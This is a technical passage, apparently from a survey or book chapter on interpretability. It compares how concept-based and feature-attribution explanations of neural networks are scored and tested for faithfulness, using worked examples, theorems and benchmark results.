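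But the model's own output for this input might be 2.8. The missing 0.3 comes from whatever the two concepts failed to rebuild, and neither score includes it. The gap can't be seen from the scores alone, because they add up exactly to the output computed from the rebuilt activations. Finding it takes one extra run of the head on the real activations, so an explanation of this kind should always report both outputs.

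The rules stop agreeing when concepts interact. Let the decoded head be a₁a₂, with activations of 2 and 3, so that the output is 6. Insertion gives both concepts 0, because neither has any effect without the other. Occlusion gives both 6, because removing either one reduces the output to 0. Gradient-times-input also gives both 6, since the slope for each concept is the other's activation. The scores add up to 0 under insertion and 12 under the other two rules, instead of 6. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients would split the interaction equally, giving each concept 3, so the scores would add up to 6. They can't recover the 0.3 in the other example, because they too would use only the reconstructed predictor's output.

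### Sobol indices

CRAFT finds concepts by non-negative matrix factorisation and scores them with *total Sobol indices*, a tool from sensitivity analysis. It multiplies each concept activation by its own random number between 0 and 1, runs the head on the rebuilt activations, and repeats this many times. If Y is the resulting output and M₋ᵢ stands for the random numbers of all the concepts except i, the score is

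Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | M₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y).

The numerator is the variance that would remain, on average, if every other concept were fixed. It includes the concept's own effect and all its interactions. The table applies the index to both examples.

| Rule | 0.5 + 2a₁ − a₂, activations 1.5 and 1 | a₁a₂, activations 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 3 and −1 | 0 and 0 |
| Occlusion | 3 and −1 | 6 and 6 |
| Gradient-times-input | 3 and −1 | 6 and 6 |
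| Shapley value | 3 and −1 | 3 and 3 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.57 and 0.57 |

In the linear example, the Sobol index doesn't show that the second concept lowers the output. It also squares the effects, which turns a ratio of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1. In the product example, the two indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction. A Sobol index therefore measures how much a concept makes the output vary, but finding out whether the concept counted for or against the class requires another score.

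Fel, Picard and colleagues compared the Sobol index with TCAV by removing or restoring concepts in order of importance. On more than 100,000 images, the class's logit fell faster when they removed concepts in Sobol order than in TCAV order, and rose faster when they restored them. The same held for concepts from other factorisation methods, including principal component analysis. In both tests, they changed concept activations and ran the head on the reconstruction, so the results compare the rankings only on the reconstructed predictor.

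In the paper's best-known example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photo of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt, which is common in photos of shovels, and ski trousers, which people often wear while clearing snow. An ordinary heat map could show that the trousers mattered, but not that the network treated them as ski trousers.

### The best possible ranking at the last layer

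In their paper on unifying concept methods, Fel, Boutin and colleagues proved that some rules for scoring concepts are optimal on tests that remove or restore concepts in order of importance, if the concepts come from the penultimate layer. Only a linear step follows that layer, so with a linear decoder the output is a constant plus one contribution per concept. Setting a concept to zero removes exactly its contribution, whatever other concepts are present. Removing concepts in order from largest to smallest contribution therefore gives the lowest possible output at every step, and restoring them in that order gives the highest.

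Occlusion, gradient-times-input, Integrated Gradients and RISE all produce this ranking. RISE scores a concept by the average output over random patterns in which that concept stays fully present. All four methods also achieve the optimal correlation of exactly 1 on another test, which removes random groups of concepts and correlates the fall in output with the sum of each group's scores. One formula in the paper's appendix gives Integrated Gradients only half of each contribution, which contradicts the method's completeness, but this error doesn't affect the ranking.

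The plain gradient is not on the list because it ignores how strongly a concept is present. A concept with a weight of 5 and an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.5, but the gradient ranks it above a concept with a weight of 2 and an activation of 3, which contributes 6. Sobol indices can fail because they ignore signs. With contributions of 3, 1 and −2 and a baseline of 0, the output starts at 2. Removing the concepts from highest to lowest contribution changes the output to −1, then −2, then 0. Sobol indices rank the −2 concept second, so removing concepts in that order changes the output to −1, then 1, then 0.

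At the last layer, occlusion takes little compute and no other ranking does better. But the theorem is close to a restatement of the test, which removes contributions from a linear formula and gives the best score to the ranking that lists them in order of size. The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers or the part of the model's output that the concepts fail to rebuild.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues summarise their scores for single images by counting how often each concept ranks first in a class (its *prevalence*) and how often the classifier is right when that concept ranks first (its *reliability*). For lemons, the texture of the peel ranked first in 90 per cent of the images. When "a pile of round, yellow objects" ranked first, the classifier was right only 40 per cent of the time.

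### ConceptSHAP and completeness

A list of concepts can have high scores and still leave out most of what the model uses. Yeh and colleagues therefore begin by asking how well the whole set can stand in for the activations. They train a small network to turn the concept activations back into ordinary activations, run the original head on the result, and measure its accuracy. The completeness score is

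η = (A_C − A₀) / (A_f − A₀),

where A_C is the best accuracy achievable from the concepts, A_f is the model's accuracy and A₀ is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 1 means that the concepts support predictions as accurate as the model's own. In the "exclusive or" example, all the concepts together have a completeness of 1, but leaving out any one reduces it to 0.

*ConceptSHAP* divides η among the concepts with the Shapley formula, using the completeness of each subset as the value function. The two concepts in the "exclusive or" example get ½ each, whereas TCAV detected no importance for either. In principle, every subset needs its own small network, so a longer list of concepts requires much more computation.

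Yeh and colleagues tested the method on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with an accuracy of 0.9. Four concepts had a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.89. The researchers then appended five phrases typical of one concept to each test review and recorded the network's average output. The average was 0.516 for the original reviews and 0.498 with random sentences appended.

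| Concept, with typical words | ConceptSHAP | Average output with its phrases added |
|---|---|---|
| Direct criticism ("worst", "awful") | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| Weaker negatives ("not", "even", "too") | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| Plot and characters ("character", "life") | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| Strong praise ("excellent", "perfect") | 0.141 | 0.678 |

The two columns of numbers rank the concepts differently. Phrases of direct criticism lowered the output by 0.41 and weaker negatives by only 0.15, but the weaker negatives have the higher ConceptSHAP score. Strong praise had about twice the effect of the plot concept and the lowest score of all. Yeh and colleagues suggest that weaker negatives help with reviews that direct criticism doesn't cover. That fits what ConceptSHAP measures, which is how much a concept adds to accuracy over a dataset. It doesn't give the direction of a concept's effect, or its contribution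 to any one prediction. (The four scores also add up to 0.90 and not 0.97, although Shapley values should add up exactly if an empty set of concepts has a completeness of 0.)

Another weakness is that η measures accuracy against the true labels. Suppose the model and the predictor built from its concepts each classify 90 per cent of reviews correctly but make their mistakes on different ones. The completeness is then 1, even though they disagree on 20 per cent of the reviews.

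### From reconstruction error to output error

Kůr and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing outputs with other outputs. They define five errors, each a root mean squared difference over a set of inputs, so that large differences get more weight.

| Error | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (RE) | The real activations and the rebuilt ones |
| Fidelity error (FE) | The outputs of the model and of the reconstructed predictor |
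| Model completeness error (MCE) | The model's outputs and the best prediction that any head could make from the concepts |
| Additivity error (ADD) | The reconstructed predictor's output and the sum of the baseline and the scores |
| Attribution error (ATE) | The model's output and the sum of the baseline and the scores |

For the single input in the linear example, the fidelity error is 0.3, the additivity error is 0 and the attribution error is 0.3.

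Their main theorem connects the first three errors:

MCE ≤ FE ≤ L · RE.

If the activations move by a distance d, the head's output moves by at most L times d. (For one logit of a linear head, L is the length of the weight vector.) The right-hand inequality holds because the model and the reconstructed predictor apply the same head to activations that differ by the reconstruction error. Their outputs therefore differ by at most L times that error on each input, and squaring and averaging over inputs gives the bound. The left-hand inequality holds because the decoded head is one of the heads that MCE allows, so the best allowed head does at least as well.

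For the scores themselves, the theorem is

ATE ≤ FE + ADD.

If the decoded head is *affine*, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum, insertion, occlusion and gradient-times-input give identical scores with no additivity error, so the attribution error equals the fidelity error. Most discovery methods meet this condition at the last layer, including sparse autoencoders, because only the decoder and the head have to be affine. The result applies to logits but generally not to probabilities, because the conversion from logits to probabilities is not affine. These guarantees do not apply to TCAV because it has no decoder.

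For a curved decoded head, Kůr and colleagues prove that

ADD ≤ M · √E[‖a‖⁴],

where M limits how fast the head's gradient can change and ‖a‖ is the length of the list of concept activations. In the product example M is 1 and ‖a‖² is 4 + 9, so the bound is 13. The actual additivity error is 6 under all three rules.

These scores and error bounds don't measure whether the concepts mean anything. For example, the earlier dictionary that just returned the two raw neurons has no reconstruction error, and so no fidelity or completeness error.

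### How tight the bounds are

Kůr and colleagues checked the bounds on a ResNet-50 that classifies photos into 1,000 ImageNet classes. They took activations at two points, just before the final layer and after the last convolutional block, where each image still has a 7 × 7 grid of activations. At both points, the rest of the network is affine. They extracted 5, 25 or 50 concepts with five methods: principal component analysis, non-negative matrix factorisation, k-means, a sparse autoencoder and an autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder. In each of three repeats, they drew 25,000 images, fitted the concepts on half and measured the errors on the rest.

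| Ratio (1 means that the two are equal) | Before the final layer | After the last block |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity error to its bound | 0.25–0.27 | 0.09–0.11 |
| Error of the best head found to fidelity error | 0.91–1.00 | 0.93–0.99 |
| Attribution error to its bound, affine decoders | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution error to its bound, nonlinear decoder | 0.002–0.004 | 0.001–0.003 |

The fidelity bound is four to ten times the measured error. L describes the worst case, where the reconstruction error lies in the direction to which the head is most sensitive, but the real errors were spread over many directions. After the last block, the head also averages over the 49 positions, which cancels some of the error. The ratio of the bound to the measured error barely depended on the method or the number of concepts. The bound explains why better reconstruction tends to give better fidelity, but anyone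 who has the model can measure the fidelity error directly.

Training a new head on the concepts reduced the error by at most about 9 per cent. Most of the error therefore seems to come from information that the concepts lack, not from a poor decoder, although the researchers may have missed a better head.

A perfect sum of concept scores is not evidence that the explanation is accurate. With the affine decoders, the scores added up to the reconstructed predictor's output to within 0.00002, but that output differed from the model's logit by about 6. If the other logits stayed the same, a difference of 6 would change the odds of the class by a factor of about 400. Fifty concepts are very few for 1,000 classes, and CRAFT, which looks for concepts one class at a time, may do much better.

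With the nonlinear decoder, the bound on the attribution error was hundreds of times too high, so it has no practical use there. The gradient-times-input rule had an additivity error of at most 0.25, while the error reached 3.5 for insertion and 4.5 for occlusion. Adding concepts reduced the fidelity error but left insertion's attribution error almost unchanged, because its additivity error grew.

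### Keeping a residual for what the concepts miss

Another way to deal with the missing 0.3 is to give it a score of its own. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, represent each concept by a group of directions instead of a single one. They then add a *residual*, which contains every direction at right angles to all the concepts. Any activation splits in exactly one way into a part for each concept and a part for the residual:

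z = z₁ + … + zₖ + z_res.

Multiplying each part by the class's weights gives its contribution to the logit. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) explains that this is equivalent to giving each direction a weight equal to its dot product with the class's weight vector. With a residual, the scores in the linear example would be 3, −1 and 0.3, which would add up with the baseline to the model's true output of 2.8.

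The sum is exact by construction, as it was for Steerling-8B's remainder, so the size of the residual matters more. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to ten ImageNet classes and a ResNet-50. Its version, HU-MCD, cuts 400 photos per class into pieces with Segment Anything and groups pieces with similar activations into concepts. To process a single piece, it passes a mask through the network's layers along with the image, so it doesn't have to paint over the rest of the photo.

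The supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* reports the completeness of these concepts, which here measures how much of a class's weight vector they cover. Completeness averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.65 for airliners to 0.79 for police vans. So even with 11 to 20 concepts per class, a substantial part of what the classifier can respond to remained in an unnamed residual.

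Grobrügge and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on 500 new photos, masking or revealing the regions of one concept at a time and recording the network's accuracy. These tests are harder than tests that edit concept activations, because the original network has to process the altered photo. When they masked concepts, accuracy fell faster with HU-MCD than with MCD or ACE, an older method that groups image segments by k-means. When they revealed concepts, ACE did little better than chance, and HU-MCD did about as well as MCD or better.

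The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scores. ACE ranked concepts by TCAV, which gives every photo of a class the same ranking, while HU-MCD ranked them separately for each photo. The masking also mattered, since HU-MCD did worse when the researchers painted over the hidden regions instead. The researchers also left out segments that matched the residual best, assuming that these carry little meaning, so the test doesn't show how much the network relied on those segments.

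HU-MCD can score concepts only at layers followed by purely linear steps, which in this network occur only at the end. The residual is useful there because it measures how much the explanation leaves out. For example, one of the concepts for "tailed frog" was human hands, an obvious candidate for a shortcut. If an auditor found a low score for hands and a large residual, they would know that the listed concepts don't fully account for the prediction.

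## Testing the scores and the units

Importance scores can look reasonable and still misdescribe the model. The fault may lie in the units, in how the method defines a unit's absence, or in the scoring rule. Researchers use several kinds of test to find such faults and to compare methods. Comparison is harder when one method scores single words and another scores phrases or concepts.

| Question | Test | Can it compare methods with different units? |
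|---|---|---|
| Does the output respond to the highest-scoring units? | Deletion and insertion curves | Only if each step alters the same amount of the input |
| Are the scores right? | Models with known answers | Yes, after converting all scores to the same parts |
| Do the scores add up to what the model does? | Rebuilding the output from the explanation | Yes, if the explanations are equally long |
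| Would an untrained model give the same result? | Randomised models | No, each method needs its own control |
| Can someone predict the model from the explanation? | Simulation tests | Yes |

### Removing and restoring units

A small example shows how deletion and insertion curves work. Suppose a model's output is 4a + 2b + c, and the input is a = 0.5, b = 3 and c = 4. The three units contribute 2, 6 and 4, so the output is 12. Gradient-times-input ranks the units by contribution (b, c, a), while the plain gradient ranks them by weight (a, b, c).

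Each test adds up the outputs as it removes units (deletion) or restores them (insertion) in ranked order. The total should be low for deletion and high for insertion. Dividing it by the number of steps gives the area under the curve. The table shows the results for two ways of removing a unit: setting its value to zero and lowering it by 1.

| Removal | Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Total | Outputs during insertion | Total |
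|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | Contribution | 6, 2, 0 | 8 | 6, 10, 12 | 28 |
| Set to zero | Gradient | 10, 4, 0 | 14 | 2, 8, 12 | 22 |
| Lower by 1 | Contribution | 10, 9, 5 | 24 | 7, 8, 12 | 27 |
| Lower by 1 | Gradient | 8, 6, 5 | 19 | 9, 11, 12 | 32 |

Ranking by contribution does better on both tests when removing a unit means setting it to zero, but ranking by gradient does better on both when it means lowering the unit's value. The model and the two rankings are the same in both cases.

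In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) examine this problem for linear models in general. They prove that gradient-times-input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE are optimal on both tests when the baseline is zero. They also state that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when removal means adding random noise between 0 and 1, but their proof seems to contain a sign error. Such noise raises each value by ½ on average, so it raises the output of the model above. The contribution ranking then has a lower, and therefore better, average deletion total (42) than the gradient ranking (44.5). The gradient ranking is optimal if the noise lowers the values instead. The paper's main conclusion, that the best ranking depends on the baseline, still holds after this correction.

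The same thing happens in large networks. Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photos, and found that the methods' deletion ranking changed greatly with the baseline. They tested 11 baselines, including random noise, single values such as zero or the mean, shuffled pixels, and changes to the image's frequencies.

Insertion rankings were much steadier, but probably for a bad reason, which is that a method can do well by quickly restoring whatever makes the picture look normal to the network. An insertion test starts with a picture made entirely of baseline values, and on average 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, as measured by the distance from their activations to those of the nearest training image. Most of the deletion score comes from images that are still nearly intact.

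Rankings still change with the baseline when the deletion score is subtracted from the insertion score. Blücher and colleagues proposed this combined measure because it gave stable rankings in their tests, but the rankings were not stable when Picard and colleagues tried it with 12 methods and 10 baselines. Picard and colleagues suspect that the earlier tests included only baselines that remove little information.

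A good baseline should remove information without producing a strange image, and none of the standard baselines did both. The network made confident predictions for many images made entirely of baseline. Picard and colleagues therefore built a baseline for each network by searching for an image that brings all the activations in the penultimate layer close to zero. This baseline balanced the two goals better than the standard ones. However, part of the improvement follows from how they measured the removal of information. They used the drop in the logits, and when that layer has no activations, only the constant terms in the logits remain. The search also produces a different image for every network, so scores from two networks no longer come from the same test.

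A method has an advantage if the test removes units the same way the method does. The comparison of eight definitions of absence by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues is consistent with this, since setting features to zero did best on the deletion test. Reports of these curves should therefore use several baselines, including one that none of the compared methods used to compute its scores.

When methods use different units, comparing their curves requires each step to alter the same number of pixels or words, as in CafGa's curves. The comparison is still imperfect, because hiding a wheel produces a very different picture from hiding an equal number of scattered pixels, and the network may react to the scattering. A curve made by editing concept activations and one made by hiding pixels have no common axis.

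### Scores with a known answer

Deletion and insertion test only the ranking of the scores. To check their sizes, researchers can use a model whose workings they know. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, built small neural networks by hand, each with one kind of behaviour, and paired them with artificial data. One network computes a weighted sum. In another, some features cancel the effect of others, as when a normal temperature stops being informative because the patient has taken a fever-reducing drug. In a third, a categorical feature changes the weight of a numerical one, as age might change how much salary matters to a credit score.

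They worked out the correct scores from each network's formula and measured the mean squared error of each method's scores. The table shows the results for the handmade networks, averaged over five trials. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline input.

| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Interacting features | Logical "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
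| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.094 |
| Shapley values from sampled orders | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |

All the methods score features correctly when the output is a weighted sum, but they differ when features interact. The "correct" scores then depend on how we choose to assign credit. Suppose a feature adds 5 to the output unless a second feature cancels it, and both are present, so the output is 0. Lee and colleagues remove the second feature first, so it scores −5 and the first feature scores 5. Shapley values average over both orders of removal, which gives the second feature −2.5 and the first 2.5. Gradient methods give both features 0 because the handmade network's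 gradient is zero at this input.

When a category changes the weight on a number, the benchmark removes the number first. For example, suppose a salary of 3 has a weight of 2 with the category present and 1 without it. With the category present, the output is 6. The benchmark assigns all 6 to salary and 0 to the category, while the Shapley values are 4.5 and 1.5. Exact Shapley values would therefore have an error on both tests. The errors partly reflect a disagreement about how to split an interaction, which the axioms discussed earlier leave to convention.

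The two Shapley methods, KernelSHAP and the one that samples orders, estimate the same quantity, so KernelSHAP's much larger errors must come mostly from imprecise estimation. A user who saw only the benchmark's results might reject Shapley values when taking more samples would reduce the errors.

One of the tests doesn't seem to do what it was designed for. It covers cases where a value of zero is important, such as a heart rate of 0. Lee and colleagues write that a good method should give this value a non-zero score, but their formula for the correct score replaces the feature with a baseline of zero. Replacing 0 with 0 changes nothing, so the formula gives a score of zero.

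The benchmark is better at finding mistakes in software. In one test, some features have no effect on a classifier's probabilities, so they should score 0. DeepLIFT, as implemented in the widely used library Captum, had an average error of 62.9 on these features. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation step that Captum applied to the probabilities, although the original method applies it to the logits. Using the logits with the normalisation reduced the error to 0.

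They also tested images and text, where they knew which part of the input should matter but not how much. For text, they trained a small Llama model to answer with one particular token whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". They then measured the share of positive credit each method gave that word, where higher is better. On the version of the model trained hardest to respond, removing one token at a time scored 1.000, Shapley values 0.669, LIME 0.367, KernelSHAP 0.135 and Integrated Gradients 0.040. The order makes sense because a single word decides the answer, and deleting that word shows its effect directly. On a version trained more gently, the methods ranked in the same order, but none scored above 0.078.

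Handmade networks may behave differently from trained ones. When Lee and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the data with cancelling features, the error of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.175 to 0.060, possibly because training spread the cancellation over many neurons. The errors rose in most other tests. Some of that increase comes from the trained networks, which follow the intended formula only approximately, rather than from the explanations.

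Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoid this difficulty by computing the correct scores from the trained model itself. They started from FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-drawn birds with six parts, such as wings and a beak. The correct score for a part is

f(x) − f(x without the part).

Because the birds are drawings, researchers can remove a wing and show what was behind it. The training data in the original FunnyBirds framework also includes birds with missing parts, so an altered bird is not a new kind of input for the model.

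Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into white silhouettes, and turned the outlines into time series by recording the distance from the centre to each point on the edge. For tables, they used three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and a feature's correct score was the change in the output when that feature fell by one step. They mainly measured the overlap between the correct scores and a method's scores, which is 1 for a perfect match.

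| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |

The plain gradient's near-perfect result on tables is weak evidence of its quality, because the benchmark gets its known answers by moving a feature by 0.01 and recording the change, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Integrated Gradients instead measures the effect of moving from zero to the current value, so its 0.642 isn't evidence of a fault. A benchmark with known answers is only useful for choosing a method if it measures what the user wants to know.

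The silhouettes and time series are more informative about units. On silhouettes, LIME and KernelSHAP used Quickshift superpixels. On a second measure, which tests whether the important pixels score higher than randomly chosen ones, LIME reached 0.93 and KernelSHAP 0.85, while the other methods stayed between 0.50 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the two high scores to the superpixels, which separate the bird from the background. But the low overlap shows that the two methods did not divide importance correctly among the bird's parts, perhaps because a white silhouette has no colour boundary between a wing and a body.

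On time series of up to 1,251 steps, KernelSHAP treated each step as a unit, and its overlap was close to zero. T-SHAP, a related method that scores windows covering a tenth of the series, reached an overlap of 0.424 with the same kind of background data. Most of the difference seems to come from the larger units, although fewer scores are also easier to estimate.

Tests of this kind can compare methods with different units, because the correct scores belong to parts such as wings, and the evaluator can convert each method's scores to the same pixels or time steps. The result measures the units and the scoring together. Real photographs and documents don't come with correct scores. The birds' correct scores come from removing one part at a time, so if a beak and a tail were each enough to identify a bird, both would have a correct score of zero.

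### Rebuilding the output from concepts

Concept explanations present a list of concepts with a strength and an importance score for each. Kumar and Ahuja argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that nobody can say whether such a list is faithful without first stating how to get from the list to the model's output. That rule is the surrogate, s. If E(x) is the explanation of input x, the error is the average over inputs of

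d(f(x), s(E(x))),

where d measures the distance between two outputs. Changing s changes the error, so a faithfulness figure means little by itself.

Their main requirement is that s should be simple, because it stands for the reasoning a reader has to do. If it takes a neural network to turn the concepts into a prediction, the reader still doesn't know how the model reached it. They also require s to use every part of the explanation, including the importance scores, and d to cover all the classes. Their own measure, SURF, predicts the logit of class i as

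ŷᵢ = Σ αᵢₖcᵢₖ(x),

where cᵢₖ is the strength of the class's concept k and αᵢₖ is its importance. This is a plain weighted sum with nothing to train.

Earlier measures do not use the importance scores. The measure that came with ICE rebuilds the activations from the concepts and runs the model's last step on them. Yeh and colleagues' completeness score for ConceptSHAP trains a small network to rebuild the activations. In both cases, replacing all the importance scores with random numbers would not change the result. The same is true of Kůr and colleagues' fidelity error, though their attribution error does use the scores.

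Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on three artificial explanations of a ResNet-50 that recognises 101 kinds of object. The first used the exact weights of the model's last layer, so it was perfect. The second had the correct directions but random importance scores, and the third had random directions and random scores. A sound measure should give no error for the perfect explanation and large errors for the others. The table shows the share of probability that each surrogate put on the wrong classes.

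| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importance scores | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE's | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ICE's measure did not detect the random importance scores at all, and ConceptSHAP's gave random concepts a much higher faithfulness score than the model's own weights. Only SURF's measure gave the expected order. Agreement on the top class is a poor measure because, even with random importance scores, SURF's surrogate picked the model's top class 97.5 per cent of the time, although most of the probability was misplaced.

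Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven methods for finding concepts, using five concepts per class. CDISCO, the only one not described earlier, finds its directions by singular value decomposition, which is closely related to principal component analysis.

| Method | Probability on the wrong classes | Average error in the logits | Same top class as the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
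| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |

The order varied by task. When a smaller network predicted facial attributes, MCD had a lower error than the sparse autoencoder (2.83 against 3.16). In age estimation, the sparse autoencoder differed from the model by 3.67 years on average.

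Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful, partly because most of the methods learn the concepts for a class only from images of that class. Concepts learned from zebra images then give poor predictions of the zebra logit for a photo of a lorry. This matters for understanding the whole classifier, but much less for explaining why one photo got the label "zebra".

The weighted sum also suits some methods better than others. CRAFT's importance scores are Sobol indices, which measure variance and have no sign, so they were never meant as coefficients. CRAFT's poor result shows that readers who treat these scores as weights, as many probably do, will mispredict the model, but it doesn't prove that CRAFT's ranking of concepts is wrong.

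SURF compares outputs, so it works for any set of concepts, and the number of concepts can be held equal across methods. This doesn't quite hold the amount of information equal, because MCD and HU-MCD describe each concept with several directions instead of one. The formula applies only at the last layer, because the part of the model after any earlier layer isn't linear, so a weighted sum could fail there even for perfect concepts.

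### Comparison with a model that learned nothing

An explanation can pass a test for reasons unrelated to what the model learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced a simple "sanity check" for this. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, step by step, and looked at whether the heat maps changed. They also trained networks on random labels. Some heat maps still looked plausible for the randomised networks, so looking plausible was not evidence that a map reflected what the network had learned.

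*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this idea into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper gives a similar example in which a probe on the activations of BERT, a language model, predicted better than chance whether a film review was positive, even though the model's weights were random.

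The proposed test runs the same method on the trained model and on B randomised versions, called *null models*. T is whatever the method tries to achieve, such as a probe's accuracy. The p-value is

p = (1 + the number of null models with T at least as high as the trained model's) / (B + 1).

If 3 out of 100 null models match the trained model, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05, so the test can be run with little compute.

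This control changed the results of three probing experiments, each with 100 null models:

- **Sentiment in BERT.** Probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer could the test distinguish the trained model from the randomised ones. The later layers did show an upward trend.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers were significantly better than the null models.
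- **Locations of places in Pythia-160M.** The null models kept the trained word embeddings and randomised everything after them. A probe on the embeddings alone already explained about 45 per cent of the variance in latitude and longitude. The final layers of the trained model were clearly better than the randomised ones, but by much less than a comparison with guessing suggested.

The probes in these experiments worked properly. Much of the information they detected was already in the words and survived a pass through random layers, so the comparison with random layers measures what the trained layers added. The cancer-grade probes of Crabbé and van der Schaar would need the same control.

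The null model determines what a test can show. Randomising all the weights tests whether training mattered, while randomising one block's weights tests whether that block mattered. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe can fit arbitrary labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends stating which null model a study used.

Null models are the right control for the claim that a model has learned a concept, but they don't test whether attribution scores describe the model being explained. A network with random weights still computes something, and a good method should describe it correctly. If the weights in 4a + 2b + c were random numbers, gradient-times-input would still divide the output perfectly. Its faithfulness would be as high as for a trained model, so the p-value would be large even though nothing is wrong with the explanation.

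The p-values can't rank methods with different units, since each method has its own T and its own null models. A concept method with p = 0.01 isn't necessarily better than a word-based method with p = 0.04.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also argues that when a method finds one explanation, several others often fit equally well. In its smallest example, two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. The model behaves the same whether we keep only A, only B, or both. Occlusion would give each node a score of 0, because removing one leaves the other to produce the same output, while Shapley values would give each ½. More data of the same kind can't settle which explanation is right, but setting each node to a chosen value can, because it shows that both affect the output.

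The paper therefore recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, or at least how much the result varies. A simple way to measure this variation is to recompute the scores on resampled inputs and with different random seeds. For a probe, this can reuse stored activations, so it takes little compute. An interval around a score covers only this kind of variation, so even a very stable score may not measure what the researcher meant to measure.

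### Predicting the model from its explanation

Unlike these tests, a *simulation test* involves a reader. A person or a language model reads an explanation and then predicts the output of the model being explained, usually on new inputs. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.

Suppose readers are told that, in the phrase "not good film", "not" has a Shapley value of −3 and "good" has a value of 1, and that the baseline output is 0. If they treat these scores as weights, they will predict 1 for "good film" and −3 for "not film". The true outputs are 3 and −1, so their predictions have the right signs but the wrong sizes. Readers who see the interaction as a separate item can get the sizes right too. A test that checked only the signs would therefore miss the difference between the two explanations.

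A test of whether explanations help people predict a model's output needs a control group that sees no explanation. Most people would guess without help that the model rates "good film" as positive. The problem is worse for accurate models, because someone who knows the right answers can ignore the explanation and still predict the output of a 95 per cent accurate model 95 per cent of the time. The useful figure is how much more accurately people predict the output with the explanation than the control group does without it, preferably on inputs where the model makes mistakes.

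Studies with people are slow and expensive, so *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests concept explanations by measuring how well a language model can use them to predict the explained model's outputs. This evaluates the concepts together with how the explanation communicates them. The language models ranked explanation methods consistently, but people might not agree with those rankings. A language model can keep track of a hundred concepts at once, so it may do well with a list that no person could use.

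Researchers can use simulation tests to compare words, superpixels, rules and concepts directly, because the reader's task is always to predict the model's output. In UnCLE's user study, for example, students predicted the output better with rules than with concept scores. These tests measure the whole presentation, so a poor result could be due to the units, the scores or the layout. The automatic interpretation score for sparse autoencoder features is a narrower simulation test that checks only a feature's name.

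The fraud study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measured whether people made better decisions with a model, and in the studies of MorphoSHAP and CafGa, people preferred one explanation to another. Both are also different from predicting what the model will do.

### When faithfulness and understandability conflict

Simulation combines two properties that Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, define separately. An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it reproduces the model's outputs, and *understandable* to the degree that people can follow it. Their method takes a set of images in which people have labelled the concepts. It learns one function from the model's activations to the concepts and another from the concepts to the output, while minimising

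λ₁ · L_mimic + λ₂ · L_align.

L_mimic measures how far the explanation's output is from the model's, and L_align measures how far the predicted concepts are from the human labels. The two constants determine how much each error counts.

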